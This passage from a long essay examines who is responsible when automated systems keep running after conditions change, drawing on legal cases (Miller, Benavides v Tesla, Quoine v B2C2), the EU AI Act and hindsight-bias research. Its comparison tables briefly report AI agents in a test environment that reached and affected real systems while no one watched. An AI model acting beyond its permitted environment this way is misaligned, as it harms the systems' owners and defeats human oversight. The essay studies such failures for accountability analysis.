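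Victims can be compensated without anyone being found at fault. Goetze recalls that in the 1990s the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for software developers, who would have to compensate victims even if they had done nothing wrong. Matthias mentions taxation and insurance as older ways of spreading the cost of accidents that are no one's fault. But under these arrangements nobody has to establish who should have stopped the machine, and a company that can insure against the payments may find it cheaper to keep paying than to prevent the harm.

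Others deny that there is a gap, or that it would matter. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, which people can adapt to new technologies and even direct at the machines themselves. Correcting a machine may prevent another accident, but it leaves the victim with nobody to question. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who believe in the gap must say more precisely when it occurs and explain why it would be bad. His first challenge is persuasive here, because in most of these cases an identifiable person or body had weeks or months in which they could have halted the process. The second is less persuasive where a public authority is involved, because the people who lost their welfare payments had an interest not only in compensation but in hearing who had allowed the cancellations to continue, and why.

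Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, which makes that interest easier to describe.

- A culpability gap occurs when nobody can fairly be blamed. This is the gap Matthias describes.
- A moral accountability gap occurs when people who work with a system cannot explain to others, or to themselves, why they acted on its output.
- A public accountability gap occurs when citizens cannot get an explanation of a decision from the public body that took it.
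- An active responsibility gap occurs when the people who design or use a system are not aware enough, able enough or motivated enough to prevent harm.

The gaps can exist separately. After September 2023 there was little doubt about which department had to deal with the Australian cancellations, so culpability was not the main difficulty. But claimants heard nothing about the problem for well over a year. Knight had an active responsibility gap because staff did not know they were supposed to disconnect a faulty router, and better machine learning would not have solved this problem or the Australian one.

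### Letting a process run

Most of this debate concerns a single harmful act. When a system keeps running, the question of responsibility arises continually, because the people in charge could stop it at any moment. Each further decision the system makes results partly from their failure to stop it.

Not knowing about a problem is a good excuse for failing to stop a process until the warning arrives, and needing time to think is a good excuse for a while after that. Suppose that from time *k* somebody has the knowledge, authority and means to stop a process, that they reasonably need a period *r* to act, and that the process ends at time *h*. They can fairly be held responsible, as someone who failed to stop it, for the harm done between *k* + *r* and *h*. This does not make each minute of delay a separate wrong.

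In the Australian case, the department's responsibility for the roughly 360 cancellations that followed the lawyers' warning depends on *r*. If the department should have paused the cancellations as soon as it heard the warning, it is responsible for all of them. If it could reasonably wait for the draft advice in March 2024, as the Ombudsman was inclined to accept, it is responsible for about 120. If it needed the lawyers' firmer conclusions in July, as its Secretary maintained, it is responsible for almost none. Responsibility for designing and checking the process is separate and also covers the earlier cancellations.

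One objection to holding people responsible for not stopping a system is that people are usually less responsible for what they allow than for what they do. English criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only where the person had a duty to act. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered this issue in *R v Miller* (1983). James Miller, who was squatting in a house in Birmingham, fell asleep on a mattress with a lit cigarette. He woke to find the mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire, and a jury convicted him of arson.

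Miller had not meant to start the fire, and by the time he knew about it he was no longer doing anything. The Court of Appeal dealt with this by treating everything from lighting the cigarette to walking away as one continuous act. The Lords upheld the conviction but preferred to reason that someone who unknowingly creates a danger must do what they can to deal with it once they become aware of it. Miller could have put the fire out or called for help, and his guilt depended on his state of mind when he chose to do neither.

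*Miller* closely resembles a case in which an organisation starts an automated process that seems safe, discovers that it has become dangerous, and leaves it running. If the reasoning in *Miller* applies, it makes no difference that the software was lawful or accurate at the start, or that nobody made a new decision to continue.

The comparison is limited because *Miller* concerns criminal damage and does not establish a general duty to switch off software. Miller also saw the smoke, whereas the Australian department's warning was a lawyer's doubt. A later English case, *R v Evans* (2009), extended the duty in manslaughter cases to people who ought reasonably to have known that a danger they had helped create had become life-threatening. Miller dropped the cigarette himself, but the manager of an old system may have inherited it from someone who left years ago. That manager's duty has to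 come from the job, although the organisation still created the danger.

The duty will not always be to halt the system, because switching off a medical alert may lead to deaths, whereas putting out a smouldering mattress does no harm.

### Blaming the nearest person

When a process does harm, the person closest to it is the easiest to find and blame. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technical system and the organisation behind it.

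One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out as if it had closed, because the light showed only whether the closing signal had been sent. The operators were formally in charge of the reactor but did not know the valve was open. They relied on the panel light, made the accident worse, and received much of the blame.

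Blaming someone for not stopping a process is fair only if they had four things.

- Information: they had evidence that conditions had changed, and the evidence did not come only from the process they were supposed to check.
- Authority: they could order a halt without first having to persuade somebody who was not available, and without fear of punishment for a false alarm.
- Means: their order would actually stop the process, including decisions already in the queue.
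- Time: they could understand the problem and act before the harm was done.

Amer and colleagues similarly want institutions to give accountable people information, time and authority, and regard a human approval step alone as a token gesture. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that software can carry on after a reviewer records a rejection. A review controls the software only if the system enforces the reviewer's decision.

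By these tests, Cruise's remote agents were not to blame for the car moving off, because they had no time to stop it. Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade them to change the algorithm's classifications lacked authority. An officer who approved the Minab target from an undated label lacked information. Knight's engineers had time and could physically disconnect the router, but nobody had told them they were allowed to.

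Failing one of these tests excuses an operator but not the people who arranged the work. If reviewers had no recent image of a building, for example, somebody had decided that they did not need one. The senior commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike met all four tests, including the one for time, since their own side chose the date of the war.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

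The AI Act turns several of these conditions into legal duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much (European Commission). This covers information and means. Under Article 26, a deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and monitor the system as the provider's instructions direct (European Commission, *Article 26*). These duties don't explicitly include giving overseers enough time, though a court could interpret "support" to include it.

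Under Article 26, a deployer must also suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed. "Reason to consider" is a low threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital would have met it when nurses complained, before anyone had shown that the sepsis alerts were wrong. If Article 26 had covered the Australian department's system, the department could not have waited for final legal advice before suspending the system.

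The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Legislators gave the lack of technical standards as one reason. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards had been published by then. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

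Providers' duty to monitor their systems after sale is in Chapter IX of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The postponement, as set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, covers only parts of Chapter III, so the monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect until they apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

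The regulation also leaves out many older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers may even keep selling new units of the same model as long as they leave the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For other systems, the exemption depends on whether the software has changed, but in most of these cases the danger came from unchanged software running in changed conditions. A hospital could use an exempt alert for years, however much its patient population changed.

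Even with every duty in force, the Act would clearly have covered only one of the six cases, the sepsis alert, had they happened in the EU. It does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, which probably excludes Knight's router and the Australian system. It also excludes military systems and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Vehicles fall mainly under their own safety rules.

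One detail of the new regulation does account for processes that continue. The EU's AI Office has five years to act on an infringement by a company it supervises directly. If the infringement is a continuing one, the five years begin only on the day it ends, so the deadline cannot pass while the company leaves the breach in place.

### Product liability while the manufacturer keeps control

The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes liability without fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Somebody injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

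Under the 1985 directive that it replaces, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. That defence suited products that the manufacturer could not change after selling them. Under the new directive, a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect results from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as these were within its control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. Courts judge what safety people were entitled to expect as of the moment the product left the manufacturer's control, which for a connected car or a hosted service may be years after the sale.

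A provider that can still update a model may therefore be liable for leaving it unchanged after conditions change. Courts have not yet decided whether drift creates a need for an update in this sense. The provision's wording refers to safety in general, though manufacturers may argue that it mainly covers security flaws.

The directive covers a narrower range of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim. It would help a pedestrian dragged by a robotaxi, but not a stockbroker with trading losses or a claimant whose benefits stopped. It also places liability on manufacturers, so a hospital that keeps using a failing alert is liable only under national law, usually if it was negligent. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made such claims against users of AI easier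 to prove.

### A divided verdict: *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla, whose Autopilot driver-assistance system was helping him. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

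McGee was not a crumple zone, because he could have looked at the road and braked, and according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), he was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla was also at fault because the car lacked a restriction on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The missing restriction is the most relevant here, since it would have kept Autopilot from operating on a road that the plaintiffs said was unsuitable for it.

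In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The company had to pay $42.6 million in compensation for its third of the victims' losses, and $200 million in punitive damages for its own conduct. Tesla's share of the fault therefore determined less than a fifth of the $243 million total. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement.

Tesla asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, but in February 2026 she refused, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. The company appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and three allied groups filed the brief supporting Tesla. They argue that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect any of the three features, that braking for objects beside the road would make cars brake for no reason, and that the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding safety technology.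 Their point about false braking is fair. Their claim about what buyers expected is weaker for the other two features, because General Motors had been selling a system with both a road restriction and a driver-facing camera since 2017, though only on one expensive model.

Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, also wants the verdict overturned. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, the states want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer.

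The outcome of a case like this can also depend on the date by which the court judges the product. The Chamber cites a Florida statute under which a court considers what was known when the product was made. Under the new EU directive, a court would consider the car as it was when it left the manufacturer's control. The difference would have mattered little for a 2019 car that crashed in April 2019, but it could decide a case about a car that crashes after seven years of updates.

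### The six cases compared

In the table, "knew" means somebody had a specific sign of trouble while they could still have prevented some of the harm. The last row covers only Anthropic's four incidents.

| Case | Who knew | Who could stop it | Who had the duty | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Senior staff, who saw the positions growing | Technology staff, who had no instructions to do so | Knight, under the market access rule | Knight, and traders who got worse prices |
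| Sepsis alerts | Nurses, then the hospital's AI committee | The committee, which did | The hospital, through the committee | Nurses, in extra work; possibly patients while the alert was off |
| Australian welfare payments | The employment department, from September 2023 | The department's Secretary | The department and Services Australia | People who lost payments; later the government, in part |
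| Cruise | Nobody before the car moved off; senior leaders the next morning | Engineers, by design; afterwards, senior leaders | Cruise, as provider and deployer | The pedestrian, in injuries; Cruise, in a settlement and fines; staff who lost their jobs |
| Minab | Reportedly an analyst in 2019, and commanders who saw general warnings | The commanders | Those who planned and approved the attack | The dead and their families |
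| AI agents | No person during the runs, though the models noted signs | Anthropic and Irregular, had they been watching | Anthropic, and Irregular for the test environment | The owners of the systems, with repair help from Anthropic |

Somebody had a duty in every case in the table, so none is a complete responsibility gap. But the people who knew about the problem often could not act on it. Michigan was the only case in which a warning quickly reached a body with both the authority and the means to stop the system. In Australia, one department had the warning, the authority and the means for almost ten months.

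Knight bore most of its own loss, which gave its owners a strong reason to want better controls. In the Australian and Minab cases, the people harmed first had no say in the process and no way to stop it. The Australian government returned some of the money after an outside body investigated.

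## Whether the need to stop could have been foreseen

People who left an automated process running often say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the trouble. Whether that excuses them depends on what they needed to foresee. At Knight, they might have foreseen any of these:

- The exact failure: an abandoned feature on one server will start up and repeat orders that are already filled.
- The type of failure: the router will send orders that no customer wants.
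- The bare fact of change: the router or its surroundings will one day differ from what its designers assumed.

Nobody could have predicted the exact failure years ahead, but almost anyone at the firm could have predicted the other two.

### How much foresight a duty to prepare requires

Under the British law of negligence, the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory, and a minute or two later a reaction threw the liquid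 over a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because it thought the employer could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption. Something hot burned the victim in both cases, so the result depended on how broadly the judges described the type of harm.

For automated processes, how broadly we describe what had to be foreseen should depend on the precaution. Retesting Power Peg would have guarded only against faults in Power Peg, so it is fair to demand retesting only of someone who had reason to think about that feature. A switch that disconnects the router works against any fault in the router, as the capital threshold does, so the need for a switch was much easier to foresee.

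A duty based only on the fact that everything changes eventually would cover every office spreadsheet, so the duty should also take cost into account. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947 and that American lawyers still use. Under this formula, failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

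Suppose a process can fail in 200 independent ways, each with a 0.1% chance in any year, and a failure costs $1 million. Preventing one of them is worth at most $1,000 a year. But the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A halt mechanism that saved half the loss, whatever the cause, would be worth about $90,000 a year. An owner who refused to pay $20,000 for it would be careless, even if no single failure looked likely. If a failure could cost at most $500, the same mechanism would be worth at most about $45 a year, and the owner would have no duty to build it.

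The fact that conditions change is enough to require a way to stop a process if the process can do serious harm and being able to stop it is a small burden by comparison. Blaming someone for not stopping it on a particular day also requires that they had some sign that conditions had changed.

### *Quoine v B2C2*: a fallback that kept the software trading

In the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a programmer had foreseen that his software might lack the data it needed, and he made sure it would keep running if that happened.

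Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, which means that its software constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. The software used prices from other exchanges, and Quoine estimated that it did about 98% of the market making on its own exchange. B2C2, an English company, was a much smaller market maker there. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written most of its software, which set prices from the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange.

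If there were no orders to read, the software could not calculate a price and would fail. Boonen therefore had it add an imaginary order to its data. For sales of ether, a cryptocurrency, he first set the imaginary price at a very high number of bitcoin, then at 50, and finally at 10. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin. Boonen called the feature a "circuit breaker", although it kept the software trading instead of stopping it.

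1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords for security but forgot to update its market-making software. The software could no longer read other exchanges' prices, so it stopped placing new orders. It sent no error message, because that notification was switched off.
2. Over the next six days, customers' trades used up most of the remaining orders.
3. Late on 19 April, the nearly empty order book made two customers who had borrowed ether look unable to repay it. The exchange automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
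4. B2C2's software had too few orders to read and was offering ether at the fallback price. By then its offers were the cheapest left, and the exchange accepted them.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. The exchange did not check whether customers could pay, and it sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of a customer who had 13.5.

B2C2's two founders, its only human traders, monitored trades from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., according to the Singapore International Commercial Court's judgment in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). If faults are equally likely at any hour, 58% would begin outside those hours. Early on the morning after the disputed trades, Boonen, one of the founders, saw them and sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Although filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms, Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

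### What the programmer knew, and until when

Quoine argued that its two customers had bought the ether by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside under the more flexible rules of equity if the other side had constructive knowledge of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Neither rule was written for trades that two programs made at night without anyone on either side knowing.

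Four of the five judges solved this by looking at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so its offers could be traced to his instructions. The judges asked whether he knew or had reason to know, when he set the price, that only a mistaken person would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from that.

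The majority held that knowledge of the mistake counts if someone acquires it at any time before the contract is made, and that this person can be whoever runs the program as well as the programmer. The rule therefore covers somebody who writes a program innocently, learns later that others are trading with it by mistake, and lets it run to take advantage. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as actual knowledge. This part of the judgment matters most for processes that continue after conditions change, because it treats leaving a program running as conduct, which a court can judge by what the person knew at the time. It is narrower than the rule in *Miller*, the case of the smouldering mattress, since it applies only to people who exploit the mistake.

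Quoine lost. Boonen had known that the order book might empty, but he thought a sale at 10 bitcoin unlikely and mainly wanted to keep the software working. He knew nothing about Quoine's fault until after the trades, so his email came too late to count. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

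The majority was not entirely consistent about what Boonen needed to foresee. It said programmers "are not expected to be prophets", so it was enough to ask whether he foresaw a type of mistake. But when it applied this test, it said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" that began with the fault in Quoine's software, which is the exact failure that occurred. If foreseeing the type is enough, the case is closer, since Boonen knew that an error was one possible reason for an empty order book. Quoine would probably still have lost, because Boonen did not think an error was the only possible reason.

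### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He proposed asking whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. B2C2's email showed that it had seen this. He argued that the majority's approach required a programmer to predict particular trades or believe in advance that every trade at that price must be a mistake, and that almost nobody could do either. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He also pointed out that a mouse could have eaten through the cable to Quoine's price data, in which case nobody would have been at fault but a court would still have had to decide whether the trades should stand.

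The majority thought this test was artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade through software without reserving a right to review the results, and the majority saw no reason to give them "another last look" at the terms.

The majority and Mance disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The majority mainly asked whether B2C2 had done anything wrong by letting its program make the trades, while Mance asked whether it could keep the proceeds. Someone who could not have foreseen a windfall may still have no good claim to it. The majority's question is more useful for deciding who should have stopped a process, and Mance's for deciding how to undo the damage.

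Critics have attacked both opinions. In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Fu reports an objection by the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik that whether a price is a mistake depends on the market at the time of the sale, which a programmer cannot know in advance. Large programs also have many authors, who follow instructions, and some firms buy their programs ready-made from strangers. Fu adds that the majority's distinction between knowing that an event is possible and seriously considering it leaves customers exposed to rare events. It also makes a programmer who gives less thought to such events legally safer.

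Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, thinks the courts reached the right result but focused too much on the programmer, as if a court examined what a lawyer knew when drafting a contract and ignored the client. This criticism fits the trial judge better than the majority on appeal, which also considered the person running the program. Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) calls it apparently nonsensical to hold that the contracts were formed when the programs were set in motion. But the majority held that they were formed later, when one program accepted the other's offer.

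Cheong and Zou argue in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (2025) that the rule will be hard to apply to machine learning, because a system's makers may be unable to predict its output. They would rely more on laws against unconscionable conduct, such as Australia's, under which a court can condemn a whole "system of conduct". Unpredictability is a strong objection to tracing everything back to the programmer, but a much weaker one to the part of the rule about what people learn while a program is running, because an operator can discover that prices are absurd without understanding how the software produced them.

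The main objection to Mance's approach concerns people who have already relied on a trade. He noted that B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody had argued this should prevent a reversal. Fu suggests protecting such reliance, as German law does by compensating people who justifiably trusted a contract that is later undone.

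Dhanoa would first ask who had taken on the risk. Under the American rule this proposal borrows, a person bears the risk of a mistake if they knew their information was limited and went ahead anyway, as many people do when they leave software running overnight.

The lawsuit was mostly about what B2C2 could have foreseen, but Quoine was better placed to prevent the trades. It did nearly all the market-making, so it had good reason to expect the order book to empty if its software stopped. An alert based on the number of open orders could have given Quoine several days to find the fault.

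### Zillow Offers: losses that appear months later

At Zillow, an American property website, evidence of a problem built up gradually. Its Zillow Offers programme bought homes, renovated them and resold them, using software to estimate what each would sell for several months later. Between July and September 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 18 October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November Zillow announced that it was closing the programme and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but had yet to take over. Stopping new contracts did not cancel the existing ones, just as a trading firm's open orders remain in place when it stops issuing new ones.

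The delay between buying and selling makes this kind of error expensive. Suppose a company buys 100 homes a week and takes 20 weeks to renovate and sell each one. If its software starts overpaying by $20,000 a home, the company will have lost $40 million on 2,000 homes before the first sale reveals the problem. It could find out sooner by watching how many owners accept its offers, because people are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. A rise in acceptances might have other causes, such as nervousness about the market, but it would be a good reason to have people independently value a few dozen of the homes.

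Shareholders claim that Zillow's managers knew about the problem earlier than they admitted. *Zillow Group, Inc*, a summary of the case by the law firm Kessler Topaz, says the complaint alleges that from August 2021 the company failed to disclose that its price forecasts were very unpredictable and that this had contributed to a backlog of unsold homes. The firm calls the programme a "reckless and undisclosed bet". If the allegations are true, managers had a specific warning up to three months before they closed the programme. But the suit is about what they told investors, and a company could be honest about a failing process and still run it for too long.

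The suit has no outcome yet. Investors filed it in November 2021, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Hagens Berman (2024), a law firm for the investors, reports that the judge let at least part of the case proceed and allowed it to continue as a class action, then paused it during an appeal. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027. Zillow's competitor Opendoor settled a similar case, which claimed that it had misled investors about its pricing algorithm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). Neither case has produced a judgment on whether managers should have stopped buying sooner.

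### Ignorance that is someone's own fault

Managers who didn't know that conditions had changed may still be to blame for not knowing. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its sight. His medical journal had recently warned of the danger, but he had not read it. He is doing his best when he treats the baby, and his fault lies in having failed to inquire earlier.

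The doctor in Smith's example may be to blame for the injury, or only for not reading the journal. If only for not reading it, he is no more to blame than a colleague who also skipped it but had no premature patients that month. If he is also to blame for the injury, how much blame he deserves depends partly on luck.

In the Australian welfare case, the department also failed to inquire, since it had not compared its software with the new wording of the law. But this one failure led to hundreds of decisions instead of one, and the department could have corrected it at any time. A department that never checks its software against the law is continually neglecting its duty rather than lapsing once, just as a doctor who never reads his journal neglects his duty again with every issue.

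Gideon Rosen, another philosopher, argued in 2004 that we are seldom entitled to blame anyone in such cases.

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance deserves blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if they were to blame for some earlier failure, such as not checking.
3. They either knew that this earlier failure was wrong or did not. If they did not, the first two steps apply again.
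4. So blame always depends on somebody having knowingly done wrong at some point.
5. We can rarely be confident that anyone did, so we can rarely be confident that anyone deserves blame.

Several philosophers reject the idea that people are to blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some point. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from arrogance, laziness or overconfidence, if they had the ability and opportunity to do better. George Sher, in a 2009 book, describes a woman who forgets her dog in a hot car while she deals with a problem at her children's school. She doesn't choose to forget the dog, but most people would hold her responsible. Rosen could answer that nobody chooses to be lazy or forgetful. The dispute is unresolved, but his conclusion is hard to accept because it would excuse much ordinary carelessness.

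Even if Rosen is right, his argument excuses fewer people in organisations than one might expect. A manager who knows that a review is due and skips it has knowingly failed to check. People can also know that they are ignorant. Alexander Guerrero argued in 2007 that someone who knows that they do not know whether killing a thing would be seriously wrong should generally not kill it. He was writing about moral uncertainty, but his reasoning also applies to uncertainty about facts. Rosen's argument therefore does little to excuse the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike. It does more to excuse the Australian policy staff, who apparently each believed that someone else had understood the change.

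When the law relies on constructive knowledge, an organisation cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knowingly did wrong. A court asks what a reasonable person in the organisation's position would have known.

### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

It is difficult to judge what a reasonable person would have known when you know what happened next. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this with 76 Stanford students, who watched a slide show with a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter, when ice or debris might collect under it and cause a $1 million flood. By Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

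One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing. The other two heard almost the same evidence as a trial set after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In one of the trials, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to imagine other ways events could have turned out.

| Group | Students | Said the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
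|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 25 | 24% |
| After the flood | 26 | 58% |
| After the flood, with the judge's warning | 25 | 56% |

Most of those who knew about the flood therefore condemned a decision that three-quarters of the others had thought right, and the warning made no real difference. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the students decided alone, without the discussion a jury would have or any instructions about the burden of proof. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. But Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich later found hindsight bias in an experiment with 167 US magistrate judges too, so legal training does not remove it.

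Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that the first group was wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, but the evidence in the recording suggests otherwise. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%. If a blockage could cause a flood only in such a year, the chance of a flood in any given year was below 10%, even if the bridge was blocked every time.

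Some of the shift in hindsight could be rational. Suppose the annual chance of a flood is either 3% or 15%, and the two seem equally likely. The average is 9%, so the operator is not worth hiring. If a flood comes in the first winter, 15% becomes five times as likely as 3%, and the average rises to 13%. Someone who now says that the operator was worth the money is reasoning correctly about the river. But the city did not have that information when it decided, so it would be unfair to call the decision careless. This may be one reason telling people to avoid hindsight is not very effective.

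*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, in which knowing that an accident happened can lead people to assume that whoever caused it was careless. A juror could correctly put the chance of a flood at 5% and still judge the city careless because it ruined a bakery.

Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier studies reduced hindsight bias by making people write down reasons why events might have gone differently. Organisations can reduce it more reliably by setting a limit in advance, such as $2 million for a position. An investigator can then check whether the position exceeded the limit without having to imagine what the risk looked like at the time.

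### Whether supervisors notice

In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people performed several flight tasks on a simulator while automation monitored the engines. They detected about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. A supervisor has little reason to keep checking a system that has behaved the same way for a long time.

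More recent experiments suggest that people may fail to intervene even when they are watching. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues, drivers supervised an almost perfect automated car on a test track for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane, and the driver had to act. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, but 21 of the 76 still crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. They had seen it but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

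Experience helps people catch an automated system's mistakes, but even experienced people miss many. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 80% and 20% correctly.

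These experiments involve sudden or isolated errors over a short period, so they do not show how well people notice drift over several months. Drift may be harder to notice because each day looks much like the one before. The nurses in Michigan did notice a gradual change, but it was adding to their own work. The experiments suggest that an organisation should expect supervisors to miss some problems and needs another safeguard.

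### The signals in the six cases

The table sorts the signs of trouble in each case by whether anyone responsible saw them. "Unread" means a sign existed but did not reach the people who needed it. "Not built" means a simple check would have produced one.

| Case | Before the harm began | While it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Unread: emails about the fault | Seen: positions far above the limit |
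| Sepsis alerts | Not built: a daily check on the share of patients with an alert | Seen: nurses' complaints |
| Australian welfare payments | Not built: a comparison of the software with the amended law | Seen, from September 2023: the lawyers' warning |
| Cruise | No signal in time for a person to stop the car moving off | Unread: a camera view of the pedestrian's legs, which the software failed to identify |
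| Minab | Unread: an analyst's note and the school's website. Reportedly seen: warnings about old data | Probably no signal between the missiles |
| AI agents | Not built: a test of whether the internet connection was open | Unread: the models' remarks about real systems |

The two entries without a signal cover very short periods, and in both cases people had made the important decisions earlier. A cumulative sum test on the sepsis alerts would have detected the problem at most a week before the nurses did, so failing to build a signal is not always a serious omission. Comparing the Australian software with the new law could have prevented all the unlawful cancellations.

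Hindsight affects this table as well. Investigators search for signs after an accident, when they know which ones matter, and nobody counts the similar emails and odd remarks that came to nothing. The unread signals are therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than they appear. Signs whose meaning was clear at the time, such as Knight's breach of its own limit or the lawyers' warning in Australia, are stronger evidence.

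## What an explanation given afterwards can and cannot show

When an automated decision has done harm, people want to know why the software produced that result and why the organisation was still running it. An accurate answer to the first question may not help with the second. An Australian job seeker who lost her payment in 2023 could have been told, correctly, that she had failed a third time in the Penalty Zone and that an officer had rejected her excuse, without learning that the law had changed the year before. To find out why the cancellations continued, the Ombudsman had to examine how two agencies had prepared for the amendment and what they did after a lawyer's warning.

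*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) uses the term "explanandum" for what is being explained, and separates its context from the context in which the explanation is given. In the paper's example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart machine, gives up, and later receives a notification about it on his phone. For software that still makes decisions after conditions have changed, the two contexts can be years apart. The explanandum also differs, since one question is about a model and the other is about what people in an organisation did.

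### What the usual methods calculate

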